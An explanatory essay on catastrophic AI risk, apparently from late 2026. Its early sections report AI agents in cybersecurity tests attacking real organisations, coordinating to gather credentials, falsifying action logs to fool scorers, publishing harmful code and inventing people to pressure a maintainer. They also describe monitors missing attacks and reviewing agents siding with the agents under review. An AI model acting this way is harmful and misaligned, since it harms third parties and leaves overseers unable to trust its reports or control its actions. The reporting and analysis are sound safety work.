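OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't realise what this meant. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the agents stopped running on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate.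 According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how the company's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

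The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

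Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. But when its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 was biased towards interpreting evidence in ways that let it continue, and that it was reckless about the harm this might cause. The company also says it should have been more careful about treating what a model writes as proof of what it believes. The same caution applies to the reasoning of the agents at OpenAI.

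AISI found similar behaviour in tests it ran in July and disclosed in August. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents hadn't escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert, about three days after the behaviour began, and has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of trying to complete a difficult task. Security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier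 (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), a term that may help explain misalignment to people who have never heard of it.

### How far the incidents support the argument

The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can take harmful actions nobody authorised, and that large numbers of them can coordinate to do so. They also give some support to the claim that agents seek resources even when their goals differ. OpenAI found that some agents set aside their own exercises and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

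The evidence about concealment is mixed. Agents at OpenAI found ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries that they found were small tests, and in the cases they saw, the entries were meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. A system that could hide a long-term plan from its developers would have to be much better at concealment.

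None of the incidents shows a lasting aim to take power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own models, and the OpenAI agents' main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the attack turned up nothing that would help pass the test. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the OpenAI agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour had developed in training.

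All of these agents were also working on hacking exercises with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI later found that its model could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A charity using an ordinary assistant to write grant applications therefore has little reason to expect similar behavior.

People who accept these facts still disagree about how worrying they are. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This fits the evidence better than a plot against humanity does. But it's only partly reassuring, because the argument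 about loss of control predicts agents that pursue their tasks too hard and doesn't require a plot. The incidents lacked the other conditions for a catastrophe, which are goals that outlast a single task and enough power to resist the people who try to intervene.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor without human help, and the successor then does the same. This could leave people much less time to find and correct mistakes.

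Suppose it takes 12 months to build the next generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed to build the one after it. Four generations would then arrive within two years instead of four, at intervals of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If safety researchers need six months to study each one, they would finish studying the first as the second appears, but the third would appear when they are halfway through the second. A system with flawed goals could also pass them on if it designs its own successor. The halving is invented for this example, and real progress might be much slower, since experiments take time, chips are scarce and good ideas may become harder to find.

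The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. If that pace continued, AI would advance about as much during a one-year safety project as it used to in two years.

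This is still some way from recursive self-improvement. According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. It also found signs that AI would soon do more on its own. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled. Either the staff overestimated the benefit or much of their extra work did little to improve the models.

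The doubling is also quite uncertain. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team and says the estimate concerns "well specified tasks", which leaves out much of what people do at work. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could help others go faster, and accepted that the omissions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

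The blogger thezvi finds the result more alarming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a well-informed forecast was too low. One year of data from one company is a weak basis for predicting a date, but METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

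METR took a milder view of present danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning.

### What alignment research can and cannot do

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and to detect when they don't. It can already make bad behaviour less common. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a system that people need to trust.

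Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic therefore can't be sure how they would behave in a real situation. The company also failed to find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its tests before release had not shown that the model would behave so badly. Researchers can add a test for each failure they learn about, but they don't yet have a way to show that there are no other serious failures.

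Monitoring works better, and developers can do it by using one AI system to read another's written reasoning and alert staff when something looks wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

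When Anthropic tried new monitors on its incidents, some missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was only a simulation. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did better. But any monitor that depends on written reasoning will be less useful if models learn to leave out the important parts. Researchers can also look for clues in a model's internal calculations. In the Mythos 5 case, this gave only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes failed to match its internal state.

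The hardest problem is how to supervise systems that do more work than people can check. The records of the OpenAI agents were so long that Wijk and colleagues needed other AI agents to read most of them. These reviewing agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time, and often took the side of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out, so they faced a milder version of the problem facing the charity director, who has to rely on her agent's own reports.

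Outside reviewers often have even less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its later work on the speed of research. Better access lets outsiders check a company's claims, but they still have no reliable way to determine a model's goals.

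## Competition, accidents and the gradual loss of human influence

A catastrophe could also happen when nobody intends harm and no AI system resists its developers. Companies might cut safety to keep up with each other, staff might get used to warning signs, and institutions that no longer need people might stop serving them. These dangers come from ordinary incentives, so catching criminals and making AI systems follow instructions would not remove them.

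### A race that both teams would rather avoid

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability depends on luck, but the team chooses its safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as planned. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.5, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

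Suppose two teams each have a capability somewhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. They are such bitter rivals that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, valuing both at 0 and its own success at 1.

If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.82, it wins two races in three, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The careful team's payoff falls to 0.33, so it gains by cutting its own safety to 0.70. The first team then has a reason to cut again, to 0.62. The cuts get smaller and stop when both teams reach 0.5, which economists call a Nash equilibrium because neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone.

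| Team A's safety | Team B's safety | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 12% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.82 | 0.70 | 26% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each team ends up with half of what it could have had, and would choose complete safety if it could rely on the other to do the same.

The result depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing. If each values the other's success at 0.5 instead of 0, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Adding teams increases the risk. With four bitter rivals the chance of disaster is 75%, because each team expects to win only a quarter of the time and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. The risk is lower if skill matters more than cutting corners, and doubling the range of capabilities would remove it for two bitter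 rivals.

Knowing more about competitors can also increase the danger. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader is then only as cautious as its lead allows, and the average lead is small.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Mergers would reduce the pressure to cut corners but put powerful AI in fewer hands, which worries people who fear a coup.

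These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, whereas real companies release product after product and can respond to their rivals. Few executives would consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster that destroys everyone. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *ai arms race* also argued that teams will need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. But teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while a real team that overestimates its own safety could cause a disaster without knowingly taking that risk.

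### What AI companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its position closely resembles that of the leader in the model, which can be only as careful as its lead allows. A reasonable defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one get ahead. But every company can make that argument, and each would judge for itself whether its lead was large enough to pause.

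OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer without waiting for their rivals to stop too, which is evidence against the bleakest version of the model. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

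This fits the LessWrong commenter's argument, because few customers want an agent that might break into a stranger's computer. But the pauses were mostly short and covered only part of each company's work, and by 1 December AISI had published test results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies were willing to stop over faults they had already seen, but it is much less clear that one of them would stop for a year, while its competitors carried on, over a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

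Amodei's September essay called for global cooperation and a coordinated pace. But Anthropic committed on its own only to accepting outside evaluators, a step Altman promised OpenAI would match. Evaluators needn't slow a company down much, so it can let them in without falling behind. Slowing down is harder because it depends on other companies doing the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

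On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The executives committed their companies to technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

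None of these commitments requires a company to slow down. Audits could still make the race safer, because a company has more reason to be careful if it can see that its rivals are too. (Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger, but they did not look at the effect of knowing rivals' precautions.) For this to work, companies would need to trust and compare one another's audits. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing, though the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards.

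### What the United States and China have agreed

A company that slows down can ask its government to make domestic rivals slow down too, but no authority can make both the United States and China do so. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a hotline between the two governments might help. If AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. How much a hotline would help depends largely on details the two sides had not settled, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

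The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This matters because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, automated weapons could turn an accident into a war before anyone had time to intervene.

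Their example of what a person can do comes from the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The crew of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under attack from American depth charges, didn't know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior commander who happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it. The story supports keeping people involved in such decisions but also shows how little protection this gives by itself, since two of the three men were ready to fire.

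The talks have done little to slow the race. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, which had threatened to retaliate against the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Judging by the model, even modest improvements in trust seem worth having, but trust built on a friendship between two leaders may not outlast them.

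### How organisations miss warnings

An organisation can also cause a disaster without pressure from competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through.

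Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights. But every shuttle had come back safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know the engineers had opposed it.

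The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of the damage "the normalization of deviance" in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each safe return made the fault look less dangerous, although the crews might just have been lucky. If a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, there is still a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number the shuttles had completed before Challenger's last launch. A good record over a few dozen attempts is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

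One lesson is that people who find a problem need a way to reach whoever makes the final decision. Another is that those who want to go ahead should have to show that it is safe, rather than making doubters prove that it isn't. AI companies have similar difficulties. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one team at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet, but other staff still restarted the tests. Under the White House accord, a board committee should hear directly from internal teams and outside auditors. That would address part of the problem, provided the committee is willing to delay a profitable product.

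After the Challenger accident, NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint that had failed. An AI company can withdraw its own service, but it can't recall a model that someone has leaked or stolen. It might also be reluctant to pause for that long while its competitors continued. No AI accident has yet come close to catastrophe, and small accidents can make an industry safer if people investigate them properly. The danger is that people get used to small accidents, or that the first serious one is too large to learn from.

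### Why institutions might stop serving people

Even if companies avoided reckless races and serious accidents, people could gradually lose influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without people.

Firms need workers, and wages let those workers buy what firms sell. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too far. If AI does most of the work, much of this need disappears.

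Suppose a government spends £5 million a year on colleges for adults. The graduates earn more and eventually pay an extra £8 million in tax for each year's funding, so even a finance minister who doesn't care about them has a reason to keep the colleges open. If AI later does most of the jobs they trained for, the extra tax falls to £1 million. The colleges may still make people's lives better, but the government now loses £4 million on each year's funding. They will survive only if someone with the power to keep them funded values them for other reasons.

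Some governments already depend less on their citizens than others do. Political scientists call a country funded mainly by income such as oil revenue a "rentier state". Its government can manage without taxing most people and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think a government funded by taxes on AI companies could become similarly unresponsive to its citizens. It could also use AI to staff its police and courts, so fewer officials could refuse an unjust order.

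Competition makes this hard to resist. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. The same could happen in culture. A movement that seriously harms its followers tends to lose them, but this limit would weaken if AI systems could spread its ideas without human followers. People as a whole could lose control of where society was going even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

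Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have little say. In the worse one, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

The second outcome is harder to believe. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people kept only 1% of it, their total income would be the same as it is now. They would be in trouble only if the things they needed became much more expensive, if a few people took nearly all of that 1%, or if they couldn't defend their share. The milder outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

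### Could jobs, ownership, votes or laws protect people?

Past machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Qureshi gives the example of cash machines, which didn't put all bank tellers out of work because the tellers could do other jobs in the bank. She doubts that workers could move to other jobs in this way if a machine could also run the bank's computers, advise its customers and help set its strategy. The steady share of income going to labour suggests that machines haven't yet displaced workers on this scale. If that share began to fall quickly, the argument would become much more convincing.

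People who lost their wages could live on shares in AI companies. This would work best if ownership were widespread, but many people now own few shares or none. Owners might also lose influence over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, however, so the example is better evidence that owners might lose influence than that they might starve.

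Voting is a stronger objection, because nobody needs a job to vote. Pensioners have a great deal of political influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one since, so a government that receives a lot of money from sources other than its citizens doesn't have to abandon them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what to propose and how to carry it out. Voters could demand generous payments from the government, but they would then depend on it for their income, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. The pensioners' example is also limited because pensioners vote in countries whose governments still need workers. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs almost no one's labour.

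Laws could require human approval for important decisions, stop AI systems from owning property, or tax AI profits to pay for work done by people. Such rules cost money, so companies would have a reason to get round them, and the cost would grow as AI improved. A country with strict rules might also fall behind one without them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps. This seems too pessimistic about law in general, since many countries have kept expensive labour protections for decades despite foreign competition, although those protections had the support of workers who could strike.

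Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument for a gradual loss of human influence treats people as onlookers. He expects organised resistance, like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects results to vary by place, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies. He concludes that a smooth, worldwide loss of human power is unlikely.

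He is probably right that it wouldn't be smooth. But resistance might not succeed, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have the best chance of winning lasting protections before AI can replace them. Violent conflict over AI could itself be a disaster.

Researchers disagree about where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts much of the work downstream, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state meets those needs, people will depend on it even more. They suggest measuring how many major decisions companies leave to AI and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping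 the gradual loss of human influence.

### Similar incentives in social organisations

Social innovators often work in organisations whose users don't pay for the service. A homeless shelter funded by a foundation can survive for years with unhappy residents as long as the foundation is satisfied. Its staff may care deeply about the residents but have a stronger financial reason to please the funder. Kulveit and colleagues see the same weakness in a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and neither case requires anyone to be cruel or dishonest.

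Competition for contracts can work like the race between AI teams. Suppose two charities bid to run a children's home, and the council chooses mainly on price. Either could win by employing fewer night staff, although both would prefer a contract that required enough of them. A minimum staffing rule helps because it applies to both bidders. If only one charity promises to employ enough night staff, it may simply lose the contract.

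People in the sector have also tried to give users power that doesn't depend on managers' goodwill. They have put residents on boards, set up independent complaints procedures and founded co-operatives whose members can dismiss the directors. Members who control the budget can stop a cut, whereas an advisory panel can only object to it. Proposals for keeping people involved in decisions made by AI differ in the same way. A person who must sign off thousands of decisions a day without time to read them has little more power than an advisory panel.

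## How likely catastrophe is, and why experts disagree

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, range from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Much of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people are answering different questions.

### What a probability of extinction means

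A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI is reporting a degree of confidence. Extinction would surprise that researcher about as much as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year can base it on the accident records of similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. People in the field call their own estimate their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

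Others can check the record of a forecaster who has given probabilities for many events. About one in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. But these records come mostly from questions that are settled within a few years, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting a unique event decades away. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting until a deadline is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

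The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these numbers are too unreliable to guide governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have neither similar past events to learn from nor a tested theory like the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. We can't learn from the industrial revolution or the extinction of other species whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. This is a strong argument against trusting any precise figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, because an estimate of 0.1% has no better foundation than one of 10%.

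### Why the estimates are hard to compare

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on the deadline. If the risk stayed the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would mean about a 54% chance by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean only about 1.4% in the next ten years. Journalists can easily blur the deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a chance above 10% "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends several years earlier.

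People also mean different things by doom. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". But he also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by then, which many people would call doom.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question from the group's 2023 survey. The results of its December 2024 survey were not published until September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

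The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that brought together people who disagreed. For individuals, the table uses Hinton's BBC interview, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and two estimates from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

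| Who, and when | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 (historical) | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,489 AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None reported | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| 22 experts and superforecasters, FRI, published 2024 (historical) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
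| FRI's AI experts, mid-2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| FRI's experts and superforecasters, mid-2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
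| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

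Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", which newspapers are less likely to put in a headline than the 10%.

The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys doubled, but this doesn't prove that researchers became more worried. Different people may have answered, and only about a tenth of those invited to the later survey responded. Worried researchers might have been more likely to reply, or those most excited about AI might have been. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes the belief that its methods are weak to misunderstandings and to its own brief earlier descriptions. Even a perfect sample would leave a wide spread of estimates. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers in the later survey gave estimates of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

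Wording affects the answers too. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. The effect is even larger for questions about AI progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), two ways of asking when machines would be able to do people's jobs produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

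In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changed. The study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack causing $100 billion in losses would qualify even if it killed nobody. FRI's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, is far higher, but it is still a threshold for catastrophic rather than existential risk.

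A chatbot's estimate of the risk is not independent, because language models are trained on human writing, which includes these surveys and the arguments about them. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, the answers centred on about 10%.

### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers try to make their guesses more disciplined by splitting the argument into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the danger that AI systems might seek power. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* explains that he estimated the chance of each step and multiplied them to get a final figure above 10%. Reviewers who used the same method with their own numbers got different answers.

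Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, such as the steps about capability, goals and concealment in the misalignment argument. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance multiplies the six chances together and gets about 26%. Someone who gives each step a 60% chance gets about 5%. They differ by only 20 percentage points on each step, but the first person thinks catastrophe is more than five times as likely as the second does.

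Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which people often forget. If companies have built highly capable agents with harmful goals, it is more likely that those agents can hide their goals. A person who starts with 60% for every step but raises the last three to 90% for this reason gets an overall probability of about 16% instead of 5%.

The method can also understate the risk because it follows only one route to disaster. If there were four independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 19%. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding more steps, since few people feel comfortable giving any step a 99% probability.

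It can overstate the risk when a single step contains several doubtful claims. "The AI takes over" might sound 80% likely once a hostile superintelligence exists. But suppose the AI must both get control of enough machinery and defeat everyone who tries to stop it, and each has only a 50% chance. The probability of that step is then 25%, and the total falls from 26% to about 8%.

The result also depends on which outcome is treated as the default. Suppose someone assumes catastrophe will happen unless six things all go right, and gives each an 80% chance. The same arithmetic then gives humanity only a 26% chance of survival. Multiplying steps is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right.

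### Why some experts expect much less danger

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think a technology can be "normal" and still important. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that they compare AI with electricity, cars and the internet, which changed the world but took time to do so.

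On this view, an impressive model has little effect until someone turns it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Even after an AI system passes a medical exam, a hospital has to buy it, test it, train staff and satisfy regulators before using it with patients, which gives people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of an AI system without first making sure it has the right goals, much as a bank protects itself from dishonest staff by limiting what any one of them can do.

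They therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, doubts that advanced AI will spread slowly or that strict speed limits will hold back its development, and it argues that control is not enough without alignment. The disagreement about speed may partly depend on which industry one considers. Hospitals change slowly, but Anthropic's models already write most of its code, and fast adoption at AI companies would matter most for recursive self-improvement.

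Other doubters think today's methods will run into limits. Yann LeCun argues that language models, which learn mainly from text, don't understand the physical world or plan the way people and animals do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, argues that neural networks do well on problems like those they trained on but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, covered in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, almost 70% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. If they are right, the danger may be further away, but a breakthrough could also come sooner than expected.

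The psychologist Steven Pinker questions the idea of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that Pinker has underestimated each new generation since 2019.

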